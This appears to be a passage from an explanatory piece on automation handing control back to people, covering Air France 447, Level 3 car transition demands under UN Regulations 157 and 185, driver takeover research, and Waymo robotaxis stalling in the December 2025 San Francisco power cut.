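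A BEA simulation gives the idea some support. If the pilot had not touched the controls, the aeroplane would have rolled gradually to the left, with little change in pitch or altitude. The simulation ends at 2:10:54, three seconds after the continuous stall warning began, so it covers the period in which the crew lost the safety margin.

The fallback would have to set a known safe thrust instead of keeping the last one. Just before the autopilot disconnected, the automatic thrust control had reduced power to slow the aeroplane slightly. When the thrust control disconnected too, the engines stayed at that setting, running at 84% of their reference speed when level flight required 95%. In alternate law, an aeroplane with too little thrust can lose speed until it stalls without anyone moving the stick.

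The main argument for immediate disconnection is that automation can act on false speeds. In two of the 13 earlier cases, crews switched the autopilot back on when two speed readings agreed but were both wrong. BEA warns that an autopilot relying on such readings could make movements unsuited to the aeroplane's real speed. In two cases the automatic thrust control stayed on, and the engines varied between 48% and 100% of their reference speed. Immediate disconnection had also worked before, since all 13 aeroplanes stayed within their safe limits. However, BEA chose these cases because it had enough data on them, so they can't show how often such a hand-back goes wrong.

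These are good reasons to disconnect functions that use airspeed, but they don't apply to a fallback that uses only pitch, roll and a preset thrust. Bainbridge also recommended a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds. A stronger objection is that the crew might not know whether they or the fallback is controlling the aircraft. Pilots learn to take the controls as soon as the autopilot disconnects, and a startled pilot who did so would override the fallback. A single pitch and thrust setting also wouldn't suit every phase of flight, since one that is safe in cruise could be dangerous near the ground.

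For a failure in cruise like this one, a better design would probably disconnect the speed-dependent functions at once but keep holding pitch and roll until a pilot deliberately takes over. The alarm would have to indicate that the airspeeds are unreliable and that the aeroplane is holding its attitude. Engineers would need to test this with crews who don't expect the failure, because pilots in ordinary simulator sessions know roughly what is coming and aren't startled in the same way.

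## Automated cars that ask the driver to take over

On certain roads, a car with conditional automation steers, brakes and accelerates by itself, and the driver may look away. When the car reaches a limit, it asks the driver to take over, and she must respond. The car has to keep driving after it raises the alarm so that she has time to prepare, whereas Flight 447's crew had to take control at the moment the alarm sounded.

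Engineers call this Level 3, on a scale from 0 to 5 published by the engineering society SAE International. At Level 2 the car also steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road constantly. At Level 4 nobody needs to take over while the car stays within its operating conditions. FAME's *In-vehicle fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary, gives an example of a Level 3 request. A car driving itself in congested motorway traffic meets emergency workers sending everyone to the exit after a crash. The car asks the driver to intervene, and she takes over.

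*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving one kind of Level 3 system, which keeps a car in its lane. The system may work only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original regulation limited the system to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, but a car approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by itself when it needs to stop.

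### When the car has to ask

The regulation calls the request a transition demand. The demand raises an alarm and begins handing control back to the driver, and when the car must send it depends on the cause.

A planned event is one the car knows about in advance, such as the motorway exit on its route. The demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, a car travels 361 metres in the ten seconds it normally has to wait for her. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², the strongest braking the regulation normally allows for such a stop, the whole distance is

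vt + v²/(2a) = 361 + 163 = 524 metres.

The car must therefore send the demand at least 524 metres before the exit, or 19 seconds before it would come to rest. With gentler braking at 2 m/s², the distance rises to 687 metres. The calculation is the same as for the grid operator's last time to decide, except that the car works backwards from its own fallback instead of from the driver's action.

Unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry. The car must send the demand as soon as it detects the problem, however close that is. At 130 km/h its sensors have to reach at least 150 metres ahead, which the car covers in just over four seconds. A driver who is reading can't be expected to deal with a lorry's lost load in that time, so the regulation requires the car to be able to stop for a blocked lane by itself. Braking at 5 m/s² from 130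 km/h takes 130 metres, which leaves the car about half a second to react. It comes to rest roughly eight seconds after the first detection, before the ten-second wait is over. On a slippery road, where it can't brake that hard, the car has to drive more slowly.

If a collision is imminent, the car brakes as hard as necessary or swerves, without needing anyone's permission. It then continues driving.

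If a failure, such as the loss of a sensor, prevents the system from meeting the regulation's requirements, the system must immediately issue a transition demand. The manufacturer has to give the approval authority a list of the types of situation that will trigger a transition demand. The authority can inspect this list, but it may be incomplete, like the robots' lists of assumptions.

### From the first warning to a standstill

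The table follows a driver who never responds, in a car that stays at 130 km/h until it begins to stop.

| Time since the demand | Distance covered | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 seconds | 0 m | A visual signal appears, with a sound, a vibration or both. Films and other entertainment on the car's screens stop. |
| 4 seconds at the latest | 144 m | The warning becomes stronger and must now include something the driver can feel. |
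| 10 seconds at the earliest | 361 m | The car begins its own stop and switches on the hazard lights. |
| About 19 seconds at the earliest | 524 m | The car is at a standstill. |

The display has to show a picture of hands on a steering wheel, so the driver learns what to do from the signal. Air France's pilots had to infer what to do from a list of consequences. But the regulation doesn't require the car to give a reason for the request, so a driver who looks up at an empty road may not know whether to look for roadworks or a failing sensor.

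The car has to keep driving for the first ten seconds. It may slow down, but it must not stop unless something like an obstacle forces it to. Ten seconds is a minimum, so a manufacturer can choose a longer wait. The driver can still take over once the car has begun to brake.

As a fallback, the car stops itself, which the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. It should stop where the risk is lowest in the circumstances. That may be the hard shoulder, but it may also be the lane the car is already in, with traffic approaching from behind at motorway speed. If the car needs to change lanes to reach the shoulder, it normally has to wait three seconds after the manoeuvre begins. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off and the hazard lights stay on. The driver can't use the system again until she has restarted the engine.

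A car may begin this stop without the ten-second wait after a severe failure. Under the regulation, severe vehicle failures are those that would also hamper a human driver, such as a loss of electrical power, a brake fault or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. A failure of the driving system is severe if it affects an essential part that very rarely breaks, such as an electronic control unit. Losing one sensor doesn't normally count, so the driver still gets the usual ten seconds. After a severe failure, the car may no longer be able to meet the other requirements, but it still has to aim for a safe hand-back.

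### Is anyone available?

A transition demand is useful only if someone can respond to it, so the car has to monitor the driver while she isn't driving. If she leaves her seat for more than a second or unbuckles her seat belt, the car must send a demand. It must also look for signs that she is awake and able to drive, such as blinking, open eyes, deliberate head or body movements, or use of the controls. If it hasn't detected at least two of these signs in the last 30 seconds, it gives a separate warning, and if she doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it sends a transition demand.

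If the driver falls asleep just after the car has confirmed that she is awake, a manufacturer that allows the maximum time at each step could let 30 seconds pass before the warning, another 15 before the demand to take over and another 10 before the stop. The car would travel for 55 seconds, almost two kilometres at 130 km/h, with nobody able to take over. This is acceptable as long as the car can drive safely without help. If it meets roadworks in the first 30 seconds, it will demand that she take over because it still wrongly classes her as available, and only the automatic stop will protect her.

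Unlike the attention budget in the grid competition, these checks monitor a real person, so the car can act before an emergency if the driver isn't fit to take over. But they are a poor guide to how quickly she could resume driving, because someone absorbed in a film still blinks and moves her head, and so passes the checks.

### How long people take

Researchers have measured takeover times since long before such cars went on sale, mostly in driving simulators. In a typical experiment, they give the participant a task other than driving, sound a takeover request and record the time until the participant first brakes, steers or presses a button. In *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies. The average takeover time across all conditions was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from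 0.7 to almost 20 seconds.

Drivers responded sooner when the situation was urgent, when the request included a sound or vibration, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They responded more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet or doing something they had to look at. Response times also varied more between drivers in conditions where the average was longer. A designer who knows only the average will therefore underestimate how long the slowest drivers take, and by the most in those conditions.

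Many of those experiments presented an emergency with only a few seconds to respond, which encourages fast reactions. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton studied how people take over when nothing is urgent, as when a car approaches its exit. In a simulator, 26 drivers took over at their own pace after either watching the road or reading. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds after watching the road and 6.1 seconds after reading. The slowest response, about 26 seconds, came after watching the road, while responses after reading ranged from about 3 to 21 seconds.

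At 130 km/h, a car travels more than 900 metres in 26 seconds. Under Regulation 157, it could already have been stationary for several seconds by then. Ten seconds still seems long enough for most drivers, since both medians are well below it, and drivers who feel a vibration and see hazard lights might respond faster than those in Eriksson and Stanton's study. But if even 2% of drivers took longer than ten seconds, a fleet that sent 100,000 demands would begin 2,000 stops on motorways. Waiting longer would reduce that number when the car can safely keep driving, as it usually can before a planned exit.

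### How well they drive afterwards

Most of these studies stop measuring when the driver first touches the wheel or brake, but the driver may struggle for some time after that. Merat, Jamson and colleagues, in *Transition to Manual* (2014), found that drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane after the automation switched off. At 130 km/h, that is more than a kilometre of unsteady driving. Drivers took that long whether the automation switched off at regular intervals or depending on how long they had looked away, although they steered more steadily when the intervals were regular and they could predict the switch.

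*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2022) combined 51 experiments that measured both how soon and how well drivers took over. Doing something else while the car drove made takeovers worse, particularly when the activity used the same abilities as driving, so watching a video is likely to do more harm than listening to a podcast. There was only weak evidence that having less time to respond made performance worse. The kinds of extra information that researchers had tried giving drivers during the takeover made no measurable difference.

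That last result suggests that a better message may not solve the problem. A coding agent's stop report helps because the programmer has a few minutes to read it, whereas a driver has to read the message while watching the road. Information is more likely to help if it arrives earlier, while the car is still in full control. Weaver and DeLucia recommend giving drivers more time to take over while the automation is still active.

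### Hands on the wheel

A car can easily detect whether the driver is holding the steering wheel, but to take over safely she also has to know which lanes are free, how fast the traffic behind her is approaching and why the car is handing over control. A driver who has just looked up from a film and grabbed the wheel doesn't know these things yet.

Regulation 157 addresses part of the problem. During a transition demand, taking hold of the wheel switches the system off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive. She counts as attentive if her gaze or head is directed mainly towards the road or the driving task, or if she is looking at the mirrors. She can also switch the system off with a dedicated control, or override it by steering or by using a pedal while holding the wheel. How hard and for how long she must steer to override the system depends partly on whether she seems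 attentive, which makes it harder to disengage by accident.

Drivers who are watching the road may still not realize that they need to take over. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for half an hour. The car in front then changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a large bag that the automation would not avoid. The researchers had explained the system's limits, and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers hit the obstacle while looking straight at it, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it.

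That experiment concerned supervised automation, in which the driver is never allowed to look away, and the car didn't ask the driver to take over. A clear transition demand removes the misunderstanding that the car will handle everything. But the driver still won't know from the demand whether the lane beside her is empty, and eye tracking can't establish that she has checked.

When the automated system switches off, the regulation also forbids the car to fall back automatically to a lesser assistance function that keeps steering or holding its speed, because the driver might believe the full system is still on. The car may offer corrective steering that fades as the driver gets used to the wheel. Emergency braking and stability control stay on. This is gentler than the abrupt handover on flight 447, though the gradual steering help is optional.

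### The new global rules

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum of vehicle regulators adopted rules for automated driving systems, from Level 3 to cars without a steering wheel. Because countries belong to different treaties, there are two parallel texts, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185 (Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). UN News expected them to take effect in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*), but that was too early for Regulation 185. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) issued a treaty notice giving member countries six months to object. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do, and it can't enter into force through this process before the end of January 2027.

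*The UN GTR for ADS*, an account by the security company AutoCrypt, says the new rules distinguish two types of automated driving feature, ADSF-1, which needs a fallback user to resume control on request, and ADSF-2, which doesn't. With ADSF-1, the car must check that the fallback user is ready before it transfers control. If that person is missing or doesn't respond, the car must reach a "mitigated risk condition", which normally means stopping in a safer place.

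According to *Automated Driving Roles*, NewlyPossible's glossary of legal roles, the adopted text requires a fallback user to be inside the vehicle, correctly seated and able to take over the driving. The hand-back can't be complete until she is also touching the steering control. A person at a remote desk can't be a fallback user, although other rules allow remote helpers for driverless cars.

A car with an ADSF-2 feature can't rely on a person to take over, even if it has a driver's seat and someone in it who wants to drive. It therefore needs its own response to every failure and to every road where it can no longer operate. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises guidance that SAE proposed in April 2026 to clarify that a car with either type of feature must aim to stop in a safe and legal place when it leaves its operating conditions. On this reading, a car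 with a fallback user must meet the same standard for stopping as a car without one.

| | Regulation 157 | Regulation 185 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it covers | Lane keeping on motorway-type roads, up to 130 km/h | Automated driving in general, with or without a fallback user |
| Basis for approval | Fixed limits and tests, together with an audit | Mainly safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service |
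| When the hand-back can be completed | The driver holds the wheel and is attentive, or deliberately overrides or switches off the system | The fallback user is seated, able to drive, engaged and touching the steering control |
| If nobody responds | The car stops, normally after at least 10 seconds | The car reaches a mitigated risk condition |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. In the session notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative described a shift away from pass/fail tests. This shift gives manufacturers more freedom but also more to prove. The law firm Sidley found that the draft of the parallel global regulation set no quantitative performance requirements. One fixed number is unlikely to suit a robotaxi, a lorry and a traffic-jam system alike. But checking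 an argument that a car's waiting time is sufficient for the people who will use it is much harder than checking whether the car waited ten seconds.

In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, proposed tightening the hand-back in changes summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The car would have to give stronger warnings if the user doesn't re-engage and automatically suspend films and other activities it provides, both of which Regulation 157 already requires. If the user still isn't suitably engaged when time runs out, the car would have to end the hand-back and go to a mitigated risk condition. If there isn't enough time for a hand-back, the car would have to skip it.

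Because a driver can touch the wheel without controlling the car, the proposals would also replace the requirement for steering-wheel contact. The user would instead have to be in a position to operate the controls and have shown an appropriate response to the transition. The car would gradually reduce its own steering and braking as she takes over, and could take back full control if she wasn't driving safely. The flight 447 evidence suggests a similar approach for aircraft. An appropriate response will be hard to define, because a small steering correction on a straight road is weak evidence that the driver is in control, and a more demanding test might distract her.

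### Who is responsible during the hand-back

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the transition demand to divide legal responsibility. While an authorised feature is driving, the person who could take over, called the user-in-charge, is generally protected from prosecution for the way the car drives. A company called the authorised self-driving entity, which NewlyPossible describes as the body named in the car's authorisation, is responsible for the car's behaviour. Regulators can impose civil sanctions on the company, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. If an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays injured people directly, so victims don't first have to establish whether the software or its maker was at fault.

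Under the Act, a transition demand starts a transition period, and the user-in-charge must be in control by the time it ends. The Act doesn't set the period's length in seconds, but it must be long enough for her to prepare and take over. The car must continue to drive safely and legally until the period ends. If she doesn't take over in time, she loses her protection, but the car must still be able to deal with the situation safely.

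Suppose a car sends a demand at 14:00:00 with a transition period of ten seconds. If it drifts into another vehicle at 14:00:07, while the feature is still driving, the company is responsible for how it drove. If the user-in-charge ignores the demand and the car is stationary in a live lane at 14:00:25, she may be held responsible for that, although the company must still show that its car stopped as safely as it could. A dispute over such a crash may depend on a difference of a second or two. The recorder that Regulation 157 requires stores the cause of each demand, its time to within one second, and how the driver switched the system off, but it doesn't have to record where the driver was looking.

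The Act lets people rely on the car for most of the journey without risking prosecution for its mistakes. Its weak point is the case where a driver takes over as instructed at 14:00:09, before she understands the traffic, and crashes at 14:00:15. Although she obeyed the demand, a court would have to decide how much to expect of someone who had been driving for six seconds. No such case can arise under the Act yet, because the government has not brought the full authorisation regime into force.

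Other countries also place duties on the driver. According to NewlyPossible, a Swiss driver who activates an approved motorway system needn't monitor the road continuously but must stay ready to resume driving, and South Korean law requires drivers to respond promptly when asked to take over. China's first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a Level 3 car must be able to change lanes to stop at the roadside if the user doesn't take over, or must at least stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe.

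### Can someone who has looked away be a fallback?

Some engineers and safety campaigners think that conditional automation requires something people can't do. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* argues that drivers become less attentive as systems become more capable, and that people are bad at passive supervision. ETSC was writing about Level 2, where the driver has to watch and may have to intervene in a split second. Level 3 removes the duty to watch, but before taking over, the driver has to stop what she is doing, work out where she is and regain the feel of the controls. She also gets less practice the more the car drives, a problem Bainbridge warned about in control rooms.

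Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, decided to develop cars that don't need a driver after employees tried a motorway system in 2013. Reuters' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017) reports that employees who were supposed to be ready to take over were filmed sleeping, putting on make-up and using their phones.

Supporters of Level 3 can answer that the driver doesn't have to be a perfect fallback, because the car can stop itself. Regulation 157 requires the car to avoid obstacles, respond to other vehicles and manage failures without her. She is there so that the journey can continue after the car reaches its limit, and if she is asleep, the car stops. Google's testers had no comparable check on their eyes and movements, and no rule then required an automatic stop.

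I find this answer convincing for a driver who doesn't respond, because the automatic stop protects her even if she is asleep. It is much weaker for one who responds badly, because her action switches off the system that was keeping her safe. A driver who wakes, grabs the wheel, looks ahead and swerves may lose that protection within a second or two. The regulation allows the car to reduce or suppress an input that would cause an imminent collision but doesn't require it to, and the attentiveness check can't detect that a driver has misjudged a gap in traffic.

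Under the deferral rule from the power grid, the dispute is over whether an automatic stop or a driver takeover is more likely to lead to a crash. Suppose, for illustration, that one automatic stop in 5,000 leads to a crash. If one hurried takeover in 2,000 does, stopping is safer than asking the driver to take over. If only one in 20,000 does, asking is safer, and the crash rate is probably even lower when the driver has a minute's notice. The right choice may therefore differ between a planned exit and a sudden failure on the same journey. Simulator studies can't supply these rates because real crashes are too rare to reproduce in a few dozen sessions, and Level 3 cars haven't driven far enough to establish them.

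### Few cars to buy

Honda released the first of these systems in 2021, for use in traffic jams, in 100 Legend saloons that it leased in Japan. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot for the S-Class and the electric EQS in 2022 in Germany, where it worked at up to 60 km/h at first and later at up to 95 km/h. Mercedes-Benz also offered it in California and Nevada. BMW followed in 2024 with a system for the 7 Series that worked in German motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. All of these systems had limits well below the 130 km/h that the UN rules had allowed since 2023.

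Both German companies then turned from Level 3 to Level 2 systems, which work on many more roads but require the driver to keep watching. The newspaper Handelsblatt reported in January 2026 that the revised S-Class would come without Drive Pilot, because demand was low and the system was expensive to develop. BMW reportedly planned to leave its system out of the revised 7 Series too. In China, the government approved two Level 3 models in December 2025, from Changan and Arcfox, for trials on designated roads in Chongqing and Beijing but not for general sale.

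Drivers were apparently unwilling to pay much for a system that let them look away from the road only in slow motorway traffic. A system that worked at higher speeds would be more useful, but at 130 km/h the car travels more than half a kilometre while it waits for the driver to take over and then brakes to a stop, compared with about 200 metres at 60 km/h.

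## Driverless cars asking for help at once in the 2025 San Francisco power cut

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, has nobody on board with a duty to respond, so it sends requests for help to remote staff who serve the whole fleet, whereas a driver who receives a transition demand has only her own car to deal with. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, where hundreds of Waymo robotaxis were on the road. So many of them requested help at dark traffic lights that staff answered late, and some cars stood in the road while they waited.

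### What the remote staff do

When a Waymo car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a pool of remote assistance staff. A staff member with the right certification answers a question or suggests a path, such as one around an obstacle, and then returns to the pool. The car keeps steering and braking by itself throughout and can reject the advice, so it defers a single question without handing back the driving. Waymo's letter in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Company Responses to RAO Letter* (2026) adds that the car resolves most of its requests before anyone answers.

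Waymo's letter *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 staff on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. According to the letter, about half work at centres in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. A team based only in the United States handles crashes and other complex events. The average time between a request and an answer is "a matter of seconds", but Waymo gives no figure for the slowest answers and treats the frequency of requests as a trade secret. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) found that none of the seven companies it questioned would disclose this frequency. Without it, nobody outside Waymo can calculate how large a surge in requests 70 people could handle.

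The senator's report objects to overseas staff partly because signals take 250 milliseconds to reach them, compared with 150 for the American centres. An extra tenth of a second makes no practical difference to a car that has already waited two minutes. The report also objects that the overseas staff need only a local driving licence, which is more relevant to whether their answers are right.

### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

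Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and then take turns. A car may still ask remote staff to confirm that it can go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. On 20 December, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

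The times below come mainly from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. One is by Waymo (2026), and the other is SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), submitted also on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments. The last entry comes from Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a report on the mayor's text messages to Waymo.

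| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12:00 | Waymo begins to detect dark signals. Its cars have little trouble with them for the next few hours. |
| 14:20 | The first fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo car blocking traffic. |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts to recall some cars because its own facilities have lost power. |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual level. |
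| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out. A stalled Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes. |
| 17:43 | Dispatchers phone Waymo about a car that is blocking a fire crew's route. Ten minutes later, one of them is still on hold. |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service. |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports of robotaxi incidents than at any other time that day. |
| 20:24 | Waymo's chief executive tells the mayor that every car has pulled over or is heading back to base. |

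Waymo's service stayed closed for about a day. SFist's *Supervisor Mahmood Calls for Hearings Into Waymo* (2025) reports that the cars were running again by 16:00 on Sunday, while Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) puts the restart in the evening. Most customers had electricity again by midday on Sunday, but some waited until Monday afternoon, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*.

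Waymo at first claimed that its figures on stalled cars were confidential, then released some of them three weeks later. Between noon and 23:00, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops, an average of nearly two per car, that lasted two minutes or more and met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve it. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) counts stops as cars when it describes "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis". Waymo's count also includes stops in congestion and behind other stationary vehicles, so some of the stops had nothing to do with dark signals.

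The city counted 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 14:00 and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, making one transit vehicle 41 minutes late. The city expects that its records miss many cases because its staff were busy with the emergency. Waymo knew of two occasions when emergency crews had to move a car, while the city found at least four.

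Emergency dispatchers also faced delays when they called Waymo's hotline for first responders. They made 31 calls and spent more than two and a half hours on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo had some warning of this weakness, because in June 2025 dispatchers had called five times without an effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

Accounts differ on whether the cars could still reach the remote staff. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the cars lost contact when the mobile network failed. Waymo blames the volume of requests and doesn't mention lost connections. Its letter to the senator says that a car that loses contact can keep driving until it finds a place to pull over. If Waymo's account is right, the stalled cars had no such fallback for when staff were slow to answer.

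### A queue with invented numbers

An example shows how quickly a queue like this can form. All its numbers are invented, because Waymo hasn't published the real ones. Suppose that 1,000 cars each ask one question an hour and that an answer takes 30 seconds. The work comes to

1,000 × 30 seconds = 30,000 seconds, or about 8.3 hours,

so about 8 staff are busy at any time. If the company has 20 on duty, it appears to have plenty to spare.

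Now the lights go out and requests rise tenfold, to 10,000 an hour. Each person can give 120 answers an hour, so 20 people can give 2,400. The backlog grows at a rate of

10,000 − 2,400 = 7,600 requests an hour.

The backlog can't grow at this rate for long if every car stops until it gets an answer, because a waiting car sends no further requests. It levels off once the cars still driving send only as many requests as the staff can answer. If each car sends ten requests per hour of driving, this happens when 240 cars are still driving. The other 760 are stopped, and each waits about 19 minutes for an answer. The number of stopped cars passes 650 within the first 12 minutes.

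| Requests per car per hour of driving | Staff | Stationary cars | Time to an answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | about 8 | about 30 seconds |
| 10 | 20 | 760 | 19 minutes |
| 10 | 40 | 520 | 6.5 minutes |
| 5 | 20 | 520 | 13 minutes |
| 2 | 20 | about 16 | little more than 30 seconds |

Doubling the staff still leaves more than half the fleet stationary. Cutting the requests from ten an hour to two removes almost all of the queue. The system can handle about 2.4 requests per car per hour, and it fails quickly above that level. Such a threshold may help explain why Waymo's cars managed for five hours and then got into trouble at about 17:00. Waymo hasn't explained why the requests rose then, but darkness and heavier traffic are possible reasons.

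### When every car has the same doubt

Separate problems, such as a parked van or a fallen branch, even out across a large fleet, so a company can plan its staffing for them from the average number of requests. With 1,000 cars and a 1% chance that each will ask for help in a given minute, it should expect about 10 requests a minute and will hardly ever see more than 20. But all the cars run the same software, so a shared problem can make them all ask at once, and a larger fleet then sends more requests. If the 1,000 cars ask for nothing for 99 minutes and then all ask in the hundredth, the average is still 10 a minute, but 1,000 requests arrive together.

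In the deferral rule's first example, the cost of asking, h, was fixed at 5, and the threshold for asking was 93%. In a queue, h rises with the number of cars already waiting. If a long wait raises h to 40, the threshold falls to 58%. Each request also lengthens the wait for every other car, and a car deciding on its own leaves out that delay. The attention budget in the grid competition at least made an agent's earlier alarms count against its later ones, but nothing in Waymo's account suggests that a car factored in the other cars when it asked for help.

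This calculation means that waiting in the road is no longer the cautious choice. It doesn't justify driving into a junction with a 60% chance of being right, because an error there could kill someone. One car pausing for ten seconds at a dark junction is a minor nuisance, but several cars stopped there for ten minutes can hold up an ambulance. Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may therefore have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately.

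Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. That description fits the 7,000 successful crossings, which suggest the cars could usually handle a dark signal. But the cars were designed to stop and wait for an answer, so better management alone would not have removed the problem.

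### One answer for many cars

Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout to tell every car there why the signals are dark. The cars then send fewer requests, so remote staff don't need to answer the same question hundreds of times. In the invented example, this could move the fleet from the second row of the table to the last.

A mistake in a shared answer would also reach every car, and could affect hundreds of them before anyone noticed it. The senator's report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after a remote staff member gave the car incorrect information. The car was supposed to be able to reject unsafe advice.

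A shared answer can also be right for most junctions and wrong for a few. On 20 December police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions, and a car following the four-way-stop rule there could have driven against an officer's signal. Power also returns street by street. It would be safer to send the cars only a notice that the area has lost power, with an expiry time, and have each car keep checking for officers and working lights.

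### Fewer confirmations

Waymo also wants its cars to cross dark junctions "more decisively" when they have information about an outage. The cars would then make fewer requests, but they would also lose a check that may have prevented some errors. Waymo hasn't published how often staff told a car to wait when it was ready to go. If they almost never did, the check added a lot of delay for little benefit, but if they did so once in every 50 requests, dropping it could be dangerous.

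The 7,000 crossings can't settle this. Even if none led to a crash, the true crash rate could be as high as about one in 2,300 crossings, at the usual 95% confidence limit. Some cars also crossed only after a person confirmed it was safe, so the record doesn't show how they would do without confirmation.

### Urgent cases first

Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had created a "triage-type" system for setting priorities, according to a summary by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026). Suppose 5% of the 2,400 requests an hour in the invented surge come from cars blocking an emergency route. One person could answer those 120 urgent requests an hour, and the other cars would wait only slightly longer than before.

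Priority doesn't shorten the queue as a whole, and it depends on detecting which cars are in the way. A car at the back of a line may not detect a fire engine stuck behind it. The city already sends robotaxi companies messages telling them to avoid an area, and it sent two about the fire near Grant Avenue before dispatchers phoned about the car there. City departments asked Waymo to connect these messages directly to its software, but at the hearing its representative wouldn't commit to this.

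Since 1 July 2026, state law has required companies to provide a telephone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. This should prevent 53-minute calls, but the law sets no time limit for moving the car. The ambulance staff first called Waymo at 17:28 and called again at 17:55 to ask when a field team would arrive.

### More staff or fewer cars

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules requiring backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Waymo says it has improved its staffing for major incidents but gave no numbers at the hearing. In the invented example, a tenfold surge would need almost 80 people, which suggests a modest reserve would not be enough. Keeping them idle on ordinary days is expensive,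 but people called in from other work may give worse answers.

A company can also reduce the number of cars on the road. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told the senator that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer cars available when necessary. In the invented surge, a fleet of 260 would have 240 cars moving and 20 stopped while staff answer them. A fleet of 1,000 would also have only 240 moving, and the additional 740 cars would be stopped and add to the obstruction.

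However, cars have to leave the road before the queue forms. The city's busiest period for incident reports came after Waymo had suspended rides, because ending the service doesn't clear the streets. Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. In the invented example, such an alert would leave only a few minutes before most of the fleet had stopped. An alert based on the number of dark signals could have come hours earlier on 20 December, since Waymo began detecting them at noon, but it would also cause some unnecessary suspensions, which strand passengers when public transport may also have stopped.

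### A fallback that keeps the road clear

Stopping is a reasonable fallback for a car that can't decide whether to cross a junction, but where it stops matters. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told the senator that if its remote staff don't respond for any reason, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A robotaxi could similarly ask for help before it reaches the junction, while it still has room to pull over, and then pull over if no answer comes within, say, 20 seconds.

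Pulling over is harder in a city than on a freeway with a wide shoulder. The kerb may be full of parked cars, and the free spaces may be bus stops or access points for fire crews. If hundreds of cars reach their time limit together, they will compete for the same spaces. A car in the middle of a junction has to judge the traffic in order to leave, and it may have asked for help with that judgement.

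Someone may then have to move the car remotely. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a stuck car at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car at 2 miles per hour from a lane onto the shoulder of a high-speed road, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training. Connection delay matters again when a person drives remotely, and each car needs one person's full attention, so remote driving would be slow in a surge of requests.

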